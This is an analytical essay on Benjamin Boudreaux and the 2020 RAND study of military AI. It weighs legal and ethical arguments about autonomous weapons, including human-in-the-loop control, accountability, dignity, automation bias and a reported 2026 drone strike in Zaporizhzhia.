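# Benjamin Boudreaux on autonomous weapons and the ethics of lethal autonomy

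## Boudreaux, his writings on autonomous weapons, and the terms he uses

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human authorizing each attack. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. Some have been in service for decades, mostly to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. Since 2014, states have debated at the United Nations whether international law should restrict or forbid autonomous weapons. Benjamin Boudreaux is a philosopher and policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization best known for its work for the US defense establishment. He has written on the ethics of these weapons, chiefly in a long study for the US Air Force with six co-authors.

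Benjamin Boudreaux has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Berkeley, a master's degree in foreign service from Georgetown and a bachelor's degree in economics and philosophy from New York University, according to his biography on the website of Poynter, a journalism institute. Before joining RAND, he was a diplomat in the State Department's cyber policy office. He also taught ethics and government to people incarcerated at San Quentin state prison. At RAND he works on AI governance, catastrophic risks and surveillance, and he teaches ethics at its graduate school.

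### The texts

The earliest text is a January 2019 commentary published under Boudreaux's name alone. In *Does the U.S. Face an AI Ethics Gap?*, Boudreaux (2019) discusses a worry then current in Congress, the military and the technology industry that the United States might lose an AI arms race. He compares it to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials feared that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. In the passage that Giving Compass reprinted, Boudreaux calls the new fear the "ethics gap", the idea that scruples about military AI hold the United States back while its rivals have fewer.

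The main text, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), is much longer. The Air Force's Director of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resources commissioned the study through Project AIR FORCE, a federally funded research center inside RAND. The team asked which military uses of AI would emerge in the next 10 to 15 years, what legal and moral problems these would raise, and what China and Russia were building. It also asked whether ethical limits left the United States, China or Russia with a weakness that an opponent could exploit, and how the Air Force could get the most from the technology while reducing the risks. Because that last question assumed the Air Force would use AI, the study was unlikely to advise against using it.

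The researchers read the literature and interviewed 29 experts, 24 with a fixed protocol and five informally. Of the 24, 17 were AI specialists, five were China specialists and four were Russia specialists, with some overlap, and 23 were men. The formal interviews lasted an hour and were meant to end with a few short vignettes from a set of ten. In one, an enemy's armed ground robots fire without human permission, while the American robots have to wait for it and are at a disadvantage because of the delay. The interviewee has to say what risks would follow if leaders approved a software change that removed the wait. Another describes a checkpoint sentry that scans faces for violent intent. The team drew on these answers in its discussion but did not code or count them.

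The researchers counted the answers to the interviews' open questions. Experts mentioned faster decisions 13 times, more than any other benefit of AI, and decisions made too fast seven times, more than any other risk. But every expert defined AI somewhat differently, and their time horizons ran from the present to 30 years ahead, so the researchers could not run more advanced statistics. The interviews are better evidence of what worried informed people in 2018 than of how likely any of it was. For the last piece of research, the researchers surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States online, asking 26 questions about the ethics of particular military uses of AI. Respondents accepted autonomous weapons more readily when the enemy was already using them.

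All this work took place between October 2017 and September 2018, but the Air Force did not clear the text for public release until March 2020. According to the preface, the text "does not capture the current state of the topic" even at publication. The technical chapter is the most dated, since it treats the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a Go champion as a recent surprise and predates ChatGPT by about four years. Arguments about what machines can recognize are also dated, but those about who should answer for a killing are much less so.

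In the press, Boudreaux has spoken about military AI in general. Undark's late 2023 article *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him calling AI systems "brittle and unreliable", with effects that are hard to predict in complex operating environments. The Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that a human must be able to turn a system off. Boudreaux told Undark that these principles, "if implemented successfully, would mitigate a good deal of the risks". He also described the pressure officials feel not to let the United States fall behind by acting more restrictively than its adversaries, which is the ethics gap discussed earlier.

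Boudreaux seems to have published little on autonomous weapons since 2020. RAND's profile of his colleague Elizabeth Bodine-Baron lists a 2022 report he co-wrote on cybersecurity risks to election infrastructure, which is closer to his old State Department work. The Air Force study therefore remains the fullest guide to his thinking on autonomous weapons, though it needs to be read with some care.

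### Whose views the 2020 report contains

The report has seven authors, and its table of contents does not list who wrote each chapter. Chapter 3, on ethics and other risks, best fits Boudreaux's training, so he may have written it, but that is a guess, and the views in the report belong to the whole group.

Much of that chapter reports other people's views. "Critics have argued" introduces one paragraph and "commentators have responded" the next, and the authors often add no judgment of their own. On whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law of armed conflict, Morgan and colleagues write that "this is not the place to arbitrate this debate". They call the threat to human dignity a complex matter that they cannot resolve. In a footnote to the US government's claim that more autonomy can help weapons carry out a commander's intentions, they write that they "do not definitively evaluate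 this claim". A sentence quoted from chapter 3 is therefore as likely to express the view of Human Rights Watch, or of the Pentagon's lawyers, as that of anyone at RAND.

In the final chapter, by contrast, the authors recommend that the United States stay at the forefront of military AI. They say any LAWS it develops should be designed so that a human can authorize each use of lethal force, and should operate that way in most cases. Some will also need to work under looser supervision, or with full autonomy, "as the tactical situation requires". The authors also say American forces should be able to match an adversary that begins using fully autonomous weapons.

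The position also assumes answers to questions that Boudreaux and his co-authors had left open. If killing by machine always violated human dignity, for example, no tactical situation could justify it. They add that any matching of the enemy must be "in keeping with LOAC and relevant ethical principles" (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), which leaves the reader to decide what those principles allow. They mostly don't explain how they get from the survey of opinions to the advice, and the position depends on arguments that they report without endorsing.

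### Levels of autonomy

Morgan and colleagues start from the idea that anyone who delegates a task to another person or a machine gives up some control over how it gets done. Technologists call a machine automated if known rules completely script its task, and fully autonomous if it may proceed "without rules or boundaries". Nearly all real systems fall somewhere between the two, so Morgan and colleagues prefer to talk about degrees of autonomy.

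They also distinguish autonomy in motion from autonomy at rest. A missile that loiters over an area and searches for targets has autonomy in motion. Autonomy at rest stays inside software. It can still be dangerous, even though it looks safer, because a program that processes intelligence can point to the wrong target and a human can then attack it. In a military hierarchy, the officer who gives the order may not know that the recommendation came from a machine.

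A scale based on the human's role matters more for weapons. Its terms come from the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the 1980s described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In an attack, the first two steps are detecting and identifying a target, and the last two are attacking it. The side that completes the cycle faster can strike before its opponent reacts or escapes.

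With a human *in the loop*, the weapon may find, identify and line up targets, but it does not attack until an operator approves. The authors call such a weapon semiautonomous. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can do all of this and attack on its own, while an operator watches and can stop it. This is supervised autonomy. With the human *out of the loop*, the operator cannot intervene, and the weapon is fully autonomous.

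A system can rank differently on the scale of rules and the scale of human involvement. An older air defense system might follow fixed rules, and so count as merely automated, yet fire without anyone's approval once its crew had set it to automatic.

Aegis, a shipborne defense system introduced in 1983, shows how the loop works in practice. Its operators choose among preset configurations called doctrines. Under "Semi-Auto" and "Auto SM", a human must approve each engagement. Under "Auto-Special", the system engages incoming threats by itself while the crew supervises. This setting is for attacks too heavy for operators to manage one by one, and the crew can switch to it by pushing a button.

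So a weapon's level of autonomy depends at least as much on how its crew is using it at the time as on how engineers built it. Morgan and colleagues observe that a change of procedure or a software update may be enough to turn a semiautonomous weapon into a supervised or fully autonomous one, but that even an easy conversion can create safety problems if nobody designed the controls for it. An adversary may be unable to tell which setting is in use. When the loop runs too fast for a person to intervene usefully, a weapon designed to be supervised is fully autonomous in practice.

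The labels describe who makes a decision but not how good it is. In 1988, for example, a human operator fired the missiles from the USS *Vincennes*'s Aegis system that shot down Iran Air Flight 655. It is also not always clear how large the loop is. A person who launches a loitering weapon might count as "in the loop" even though the weapon then carries out several strikes over a long period, none of which that person considered separately.

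### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

The authors use "fully autonomous" in two ways without noting the difference. In chapter 2, a weapon is fully autonomous when human operators "do not have the ability to intervene in the engagement". In chapter 3, where they set out the critics' case under the law of armed conflict, the term covers more weapons, namely those that "select and engage targets without human authorization". The broader wording may simply follow the critics' usage.

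The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile meets both definitions, while Aegis in its Auto-Special setting meets only one. The Tomahawk was an American weapon designed to loiter, search for ships and attack what it found. It went out of service because of concern that it would hit unintended targets.

| Where the human is | Example | Fully autonomous if this means no ability to intervene? | Fully autonomous if this means no human authorization? |
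|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Aegis in Semi-Auto or Auto SM | No | No |
| On the loop | Aegis in Auto-Special | No | Yes |
| Out of the loop | Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ on the middle row, Auto-Special, which holds the weapons that are easiest to justify, such as a ship's defenses against a salvo of missiles. An argument that fully autonomous weapons are unlawful applies to Auto-Special under the authorization definition but not under the intervention definition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against such weapons, describes them as operating "without human intervention", which could fit either definition.

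The report's recommendations are also ambiguous. Boudreaux and his co-authors allow some weapons full autonomy, yet they require that "in all cases" operators have override controls and can intervene promptly. This is a contradiction under the definition in chapter 2, which counts a weapon that someone can stop as only supervised, but not under the definition in chapter 3, which lets a fully autonomous weapon attack without human approval while a human can still call it off. A charitable reader would assume the recommendation uses the chapter 3 definition. Even then, the requirement may be impossible to meet in some battles because, as the co-authors point out, an enemy can jam communications and some engagements end before a person can react.

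Specialists still have not agreed on the vocabulary. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), urge lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. The 2020 authors already tended toward this view when they wrote of degrees of autonomy.

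### Three kinds of risk

Morgan and colleagues compiled a list of risks from the literature and the interviews and sorted them into three categories. They limited the list to risks from systems that could plausibly be in use within 10 to 15 years, which excluded the superintelligent machines of science fiction.

*Ethical and legal* risks concern the law of armed conflict, accountability, human dignity, and human rights and privacy. For instance, an autonomous weapon might kill the wrong people and leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible.

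*Operational* risks are ways a system may fail to do what its users intend, through unreliability, hacking or accident. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, a Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships at close range, was supposed to fire at a target that a US Navy A-6E Intruder was towing. It locked onto the Intruder instead and destroyed it. The crew ejected and survived.

*Strategic* risks affect relations between states. The authors describe a "Flash War", in which two rivals' autonomous systems react to each other at machine speed and escalate a conflict neither government wanted, before diplomats have time to act.

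The authors admit that many risks could fit more than one category. If a gun fires at the wrong aircraft, that is both an engineering failure and a wrong to the people aboard. Anyone who judges actions by their results will consider an accidental war at least as much an ethical matter as an affront to dignity. The categories still help the authors decide where to look for cooperation. They doubt that China's professed concern for human dignity is genuine, but they think Beijing and Moscow do care about weapons that malfunction or start wars by mistake, so they look for cooperation on those risks.

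## Just war, distinction and proportionality

Philosophers usually divide just war theory, a long tradition of moral thinking about war, into two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war, including whether the cause is just, whether peaceful means have run out, and whether the good a war could do outweighs its harm. *Jus in bello* concerns how soldiers fight, including whom they may attack and how much harm to bystanders they may accept. Traditionally these are separate judgments, so whether soldiers fight justly doesn't depend on whether their cause is just. Most arguments about autonomous weapons concern the fighting, which the law of armed conflict regulates in detail. Morgan and colleagues want commanders to respect both that law and "the guidelines of just-war doctrine".

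### The rules

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the attacker must assume that a person is a civilian, but the law does not require certainty. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, then chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College, puts the threshold at the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate.

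Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive "in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In Schmitt's example, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen has not broken the rule, so long as five was not excessive. Morgan and colleagues leave out expected harm when they summarize the rule in one line as forbidding "actions that cause excessive harm".

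Precaution consists of several duties, most of them set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and must warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must choose whichever target or weapon endangers civilians least when the options offer a similar advantage. They must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

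The same treaty requires states to review any new weapon and decide whether its use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States never joined the treaty, but its own long-standing policy requires such reviews. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

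### The argument that the law already forbids them

Morgan and colleagues take the critics' case mainly from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic. The argument runs as follows:

1. Distinction requires an attacker to read people's intentions, because in many present-day wars fighters wear no uniform and only their conduct gives them away.
2. Proportionality requires a qualitative moral judgment, case by case, about how much civilian harm a military gain can justify.
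3. Machines can do neither.
4. So fully autonomous weapons cannot obey the law of armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch also demands a new treaty. But Schmitt points out that if the argument works, the weapons are already unlawful without one. Morgan and colleagues also describe the critics' case as leading to a prohibition under existing law.

To illustrate the claim about intentions, Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier would understand the situation, but a machine might detect one person running towards it and two armed people. The example for the claim about moral judgment is an aircraft that correctly identifies an enemy leader in a city. The decision to attack has to account for passing cars, a school bus that may appear, and the leader's importance, which changes with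 the course of the war. Commentary on the 1977 treaty describes such decisions as a matter of "common sense and good faith".

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Human Rights Watch defends partly with a doubtful theory. It cites a philosopher and a computer scientist who hold that a system without emotions could not predict other people's emotions or actions from its own states. That may be true, but the system could predict them in other ways, just as a doctor can recognize the signs of a pain she has never felt. Compliance with the law also depends on whether the attacker spares civilians, whatever mental process leads to that result. The premise is more plausible for proportionality, where there is no observable fact for a sensor to detect.

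Human Rights Watch considered a technical answer, the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Before firing, a robot would check yes-or-no legal constraints, such as whether the target is a combatant. It would then weigh the likely military effect against the likely damage to civilians and fire only if the result satisfied the rules. Arkin thought it was too early to know whether this would work.

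A narrower form of the argument still has defenders. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that a child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that software computes probabilities in cases where soldiers use judgment. Ramos limits the claim to close ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The title refers to a human mistake in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos approved fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to it, and two Rangers were wounded.

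Critics can also appeal to the Martens Clause, an argument that doesn't depend on what machines can perceive. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that many people find killing by machine shocking, while granting that there was no consensus. In a later report, it claimed that the weapons would breach both parts of the clause. Divided opinion is a weak basis for calling a whole class of weapons illegal, though it may be a good reason to negotiate a treaty.

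### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt wrote his article in reply to Human Rights Watch, and he mainly charges that the critics confuse unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. The Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit any particular target in a city, so firing them at cities was a crime, but an army could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert.

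So even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can be lawful if its users send it only where there are no civilians. Schmitt's examples are a tank formation in remote desert and warships far from any shipping route. These cases refute the claim that existing law forbids autonomous weapons as a class.

They do not defeat much more than that. Schmitt concedes that an autonomous weapon for attacking people in cities is inherently indiscriminate if it cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and that one intended for empty places needs limits on range, area or time to keep it there. So he and Human Rights Watch agree about the worst weapons but disagree about whether those justify a ban on the rest.

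He also objects that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Pilots routinely fire at targets beyond visual range, where they cannot judge anyone's intentions. In 1994 two American F-15s made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. When the *Vincennes* fired on the Iranian airliner, the ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

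Schmitt divides the proportionality judgment into estimating civilian harm and assessing military advantage. Estimating civilian harm is already partly a matter of calculation. American forces use a method that accounts for a weapon's precision, its blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Military advantage is harder to assess because it changes with circumstances. Destroying a command post, for example, is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is nearly beaten. Schmitt doubts that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage well, so he proposes that a human set in advance a very low limit on the civilian harm acceptable for a kind of target, such as a tank. Software might then raise the limit for a concentration of tanks.

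Under Schmitt's scheme, a person still makes the moral judgment, but makes it earlier and about tanks in general. The main question seems to be whether that is enough. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual states that the rules bind persons, not weapons, and that no law prohibits autonomy in weapons. Some commentators infer from the first point that a person must judge each attack, which would rule out full autonomy. Schmitt's scheme satisfies the manual if judging a type of attack is enough, but it is weakest when the school bus arrives after launch.

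Morgan and colleagues decline to settle the dispute, but their recommendations commit them to part of an answer. They advise full autonomy for some weapons, within the law of armed conflict, so they cannot consistently believe that this law forbids all such weapons. They side with Schmitt on that question, but lean towards the critics on the use of these weapons near civilians. They expect that "adequate levels of discrimination and precaution" will usually require a human to approve each attack, and they want operators to be able to intervene fastest when a weapon is on the offensive close to noncombatants.

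### A missile that hunts radars

One vignette from the expert interviews, about a missile modeled on the radar-homing Harpy and Harop, shows how much the setting matters. An operator defines the target area, and the missile circles there "for an extended period" looking for air defense radars. By default a human must approve each target, but the missile also has an autonomous mode. Morgan and colleagues publish no verdicts on the vignette, so the analysis that follows is not theirs.

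In the mildest version, commanders send several missiles to a large military installation several miles from civilian infrastructure, to spare their pilots the risk, and a human approves each attack. Distinction raises few problems, since an air defense radar is a military objective and its signal helps identify it. Expected civilian harm is low, and the person approving the attack can weigh it at the time. That person can also check other intelligence and refuse, as precaution requires, though approval is a weak safeguard if the operator sees only a label on a screen. The Martens Clause is barely relevant while a human decides. Legal reviewers would still have to examine the autonomous mode, because the missile has it from the start.

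Next, the missiles lose contact with the pilots and begin to attack any air defense radar that comes on in the area. Distinction now depends on the missiles' ability to reject other emitters, such as a civilian weather radar, and reviewers should want evidence of that ability. Proportionality depends on the commander's judgment at launch. Because jamming is a normal part of war, the commander has to make that judgment as if the missiles will lose contact, which is probably possible at an isolated base. Precaution is harder to satisfy, because nobody can call off the attack if a bus of civilian workers pulls up beside the radar. Limits on area and time partly compensate for this. The designers could also have made the missiles abort when they lost contact, and the commander needs a military reason for preferring the setting that attacks. The Martens objection begins to apply here, since software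 is choosing a target that may have a crew inside.

In the last version the installation stands close to homes and schools. A radar beside a school is still a military objective, so the critics' argument about reading intentions has little bearing here, but their argument about proportionality applies. The likely toll depends on whether the children are in class, and the enemy's crew in effect chooses when the missile strikes by turning the radar on. The commander would therefore have to find the attack acceptable even at the worst moment of the loitering period. The commander must also consider alternatives as a precaution, such as limiting the loiter to a single hour at night or waiting until contact returns. A launch with an open-ended loiter looks very hard to defend, although a tightly limited one might be acceptable. A sensible review would confine the autonomous mode to places away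 from civilians. The Martens objection is no stronger here than at the remote base, because it concerns who decides, regardless of who lives nearby.

### What an error rate can settle

The Law of War Manual suggests that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Suppose it does, and consider some invented figures for the missile. Beside the homes, a strike on the right target kills 0.5 civilians on average, and a strike on the wrong target kills 10. At the remote base, the averages are 0 and 0.5. If *p* is the chance of hitting the wrong target, the expected civilian deaths per attack are *p* × (deaths from a wrong strike) + (1 − *p*) × (deaths from a right strike).

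| Who or what chooses the target | Chance of error | Expected deaths, remote base | Expected deaths, beside homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves | 4% | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Missile alone | 2% | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Missile alone, no errors | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Missile alone, in conditions nobody tested | 20% | 0.10 | 2.40 |

An error rate can help compare two methods. If human approval and autonomy bring the same military advantage, precaution favors the one that endangers civilians less. At a 2 percent error rate, that is the missile acting alone, which is a problem for the critics. But even a missile that never errs kills one civilian in every two attacks beside the homes, because the blast from a correct hit reaches them. The figures also don't show whether 0.69 deaths is excessive. It might not be if the radar is about to guide a missile at a full transport plane, but it probably is if the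 war is nearly over and the radar guards an empty runway.

All this assumes that someone knows the error rate. Boudreaux's warning in Undark that AI systems are "brittle and unreliable", with effects that are hard to predict, is a reason to doubt that anyone does. A brittle system works well in conditions like those it was tested in and can fail badly outside them. Particular systems have surely improved since 2023, but for proportionality, unpredictability matters even more than error. A commander can plan around a weapon that reliably goes wrong one time in ten. If the true figure could be 2 percent or 20, the expected toll beside the homes is anywhere from 0.69 to 2.4. Morgan and colleagues warn that trials on closed ranges may not show how a system will behave once deployed.

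Because the law judges what an attacker reasonably expected, a commander who trusted a bad estimate in good faith might break no rule even if many people died. A commander who knows that the 2 percent figure comes from a test range has less excuse for relying on it in a city. The prudent course is to plan on the pessimistic figure, which would keep many autonomous weapons away from civilians even if no one settles whether a machine can make a moral judgment.

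### Making war easier to choose

A weapon could satisfy every rule on how wars are fought and still lead to more war. Human Rights Watch argues that leaders hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers may die, and that machines would remove this restraint and shift the burden of war onto civilians in the battle zone. It cites drones, which let the United States operate in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Libya without fear for its own personnel. Morgan and colleagues describe this argument and add that more military action brings more chances of escalation.

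The worry is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from remotely piloted aircraft, so it counts against remote warfare in general. Autonomy adds to the worry mainly because it requires fewer operators and no radio link. Protecting soldiers is also good in itself, and reducing the risk to them makes justified rescues easier as well as unjustified attacks. Still, the argument shows that civilian deaths per strike are the wrong measure of a weapon's overall effect. If autonomy halved the civilian deaths in each operation but governments launched three times as many operations, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

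### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In 2018 Morgan and colleagues contrasted autonomous weapons with landmines, whose victims had helped win support for a ban. They wrote that there were "not actual examples of fully autonomous weapon systems in use and involved in atrocities". On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone came down near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The *New York Times* published an investigation of the incident on August 24.

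In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officials and outside experts say that operators sent the drone to the gas station and that its software chose the final target. The drone missed and, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency story, hit a wall, and debris killed the victims. The physical evidence is fairly good. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition code. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece, says the drone also had no parts for remote piloting, and if so, nobody could have stopped it.

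It is less certain what the software selected in the last seconds. The code shows what a drone can look for, but it is weaker evidence of what this one picked, and the finding comes largely from one side in the war. Tu.no reports only that the Ukrainian military and its investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. How the weapon should be classified also depends on what the operators had already decided. If they picked out the gas station and the software only steered the drone into it, the drone resembles an ordinary homing missile, but if they gave it an area and the software chose an object there, it was an autonomous weapon by any of the usual definitions. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, a narrower claim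 than the first such deaths anywhere.

If the Ukrainian account is right, the 2018 statement no longer holds for the use of these weapons. Whether the strike was an atrocity depends on what the operators intended and whether the gas station served Ukrainian forces. If they meant to hit civilians, they were responsible for the crime whatever the software did. Schmitt opposed a ban in 2013 partly because such weapons existed only as designs, and the strike means that reason no longer applies. His legal test still applies directly, because it requires a weapon used among civilians to be able to distinguish them from lawful targets, and Russia sent an experimental one into a city.

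## Responsibility, human dignity and human control

The operators who sent an experimental drone into Zaporizhzhia are obvious people to blame for the deaths there. Critics of autonomous weapons worry more about cases where nobody meant any harm and software chose the target. Morgan and colleagues give three reasons why someone should be held accountable for such deaths. The threat of punishment deters people from causing harm. Accountability also makes a particular person responsible for ensuring that an attack is lawful. Finally, it serves a moral purpose by settling who deserves blame, who should feel guilt or shame, and who owes the victims amends.

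### The accountability gap

Morgan and colleagues relate the argument for an accountability gap mainly from a 2015 Human Rights Watch report. It considers each candidate for blame and rules all of them out:

1. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because a weapon has no moral or legal responsibility.
2. The commander and the operator did not choose the target, since the weapon did.
3. The developers, programmers and testers did not choose how the military used the weapon.
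4. So nobody answers for the death.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made the argument in "Killer Robots" (2007) and drawn a stronger conclusion. He holds that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He concludes that if nobody can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills, it is always wrong to use one. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear the blame themselves.

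The second premise is the weakest. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground doesn't choose which child it bites, but he is to blame for the bite. Likewise, a commander who launches a weapon knowing it may pick the wrong target has chosen to take that risk. Sparrow thinks a machine that chooses for its own reasons is different from a shell that goes astray, because the more autonomous it is, the less its commander controls it. But a commander who knows that nobody can predict what a weapon will do has a reason not to launch it, and its unpredictability is a poor excuse if the commander launches it anyway.

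The Pentagon takes a similar position in its Law of War Manual. The rules bind persons, so whoever uses an autonomous weapon has to follow them, and the user's duty of precaution "may be more significant" when the weapon does more by itself. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, called the accountability problem "Much Ado About Nothing?" in the title of a 2016 article. He and others think the chain of command can show clearly who is accountable. The Pentagon still holds this position, placing responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

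That may be enough to assign legal duties, but critics reply that it is unclear who the "user" is. It could be the operator who launched the weapon, the officer who ordered the launch or the staff who drew the search area, and each can blame the others. The engineer M. L. Cummings uses the phrase "moral buffer" for the distance that automation can put between people and what a weapon does. Victims also have less recourse than they would under domestic law, because the law of armed conflict has no equivalent of an ordinary negligence suit.

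Critics add that some accidents may be nobody's fault. During the 1991 Gulf War, the crew of the USS *Missouri* believed an Iraqi missile was coming and fired chaff, material that confuses radar. A Phalanx gun on the nearby USS *Jarrett*, operating in an automatic mode, detected the chaff and shot at it, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody was hurt, but if a sailor had died, it would have been hard to blame anyone, unless someone should have foreseen how the two ships' defenses would interact.

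But the same is true when a faulty fuse kills a gunner, and few people conclude that artillery is immoral. Sparrow's condition therefore looks too strict. A government can compensate a family and change its procedures without finding anyone guilty. The more serious worry is that autonomy could make blameless deaths common, and the threat of punishment would then deter very little.

### The Patriot shootdowns

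Two accidents during the Iraq war in 2003 are a better test because people were supervising the weapon. In one, an American battery of Patriot air defense missiles shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. In the other, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and killed the pilot. Morgan and colleagues attribute both accidents to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. They cite an Army Research Laboratory study in which John Hawley found that a major factor in friendly fire during the war was operators "trusting the system without question".

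The Patriot cases count against the claim that nobody is responsible. The crews were clearly the users, and they were there to stop a mistaken attack. But it would be unfair to blame only the crews if the Army had trained them to trust the system or given them too little time to doubt it. Some of the blame would then belong to whoever wrote the procedures, ran the training or approved the weapon. Many people therefore share the responsibility in these cases, and each has a partial excuse. An army can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which official answers for which kind of failure. The law of armed conflict offers little help, because its rule of distinction protects civilians and the dead were allied airmen. Any punishment would have to come mainly from the forces' own disciplinary systems.

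In the mistaken attack in Afghanistan that Ramos describes, every source had pointed to the wrong position, so he had at least as good an excuse as a Patriot crew. Yet he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could do that because he had weighed the reports and decided. Someone who only watched a screen while the system operated has much less to take responsibility for.

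Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 engagements. A supervisor who catches half of these errors reduces them to 10, but one who never questions the system prevents none and only gives the military someone to blame. Having a human on the loop is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has measured how often supervisors catch errors under realistic pressure.

Better machines may make human control harder, because people get less practice at doubting them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes a tendency to doubt tools less and rely on them more as they improve. Speed adds to the problem. Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* reports that critics raised this concern at a September hearing in Washington.

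### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2014 that death by algorithm treats people "as interchangeable entities". He said a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot grasp what it means to kill someone. Because he objects to how a person dies, his argument applies even if the weapon never errs, a named officer answers for everything it does, and the target is an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators he did not think it reasonable "to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life.

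Gunners who shell a map coordinate don't consider their victims as individuals either, so if dignity requires individual consideration, much of ordinary warfare violates it. A defender of Heyns could require only that some person has judged that the people in that place should come under attack. But a commander who sends a radar-hunting missile to an enemy base has made that kind of judgment. The dignity argument therefore seems strongest against weapons that search for people over a wide area for a long time, and it barely applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

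If autonomous weapons did reduce civilian deaths, forbidding them for the sake of dignity would mean that some civilians die so that a human makes the decision to kill. Those civilians have dignity too. Someone who thinks machine killing is always wrong can accept those deaths but should acknowledge them.

People also disagree about whether soldiers' emotions restrain them or make them more dangerous. Human Rights Watch calls emotions "central to restraint in armed conflict", because compassion can make a soldier hold fire. It also fears that a dictator could turn emotionless machines on a crowd that human troops would refuse to shoot. Others argue that fear and anger lead soldiers to make mistakes and harm innocent people. Both are surely true of some soldiers, and Morgan and colleagues cite no evidence on which effect is larger. The answer would affect how many people die, so it matters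 more to the argument about error rates than to Heyns's claim, which doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

Morgan and colleagues leave the matter open and observe that the worry "resonates broadly among the public". That gives a democratic government a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that Heyns is right.

### Control and judgment

Having a human approve each attack seems to solve all these problems, because that person can check the attack against the law, take the blame, respect the victim and feel compassion. Morgan and colleagues add that people and computers make different mistakes and that an enemy has to fool them in different ways, so a human is a useful extra check.

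They still find the loop an incomplete test. It suits weapons that select and attack targets, but it is unclear what the test requires of software that only recommends targets or plans supplies. It leaves out testing and legal review, which should happen long before any attack. It also doesn't distinguish between the ways a commander might intervene. As the Patriot crews showed, a person can be on the loop and contribute very little.

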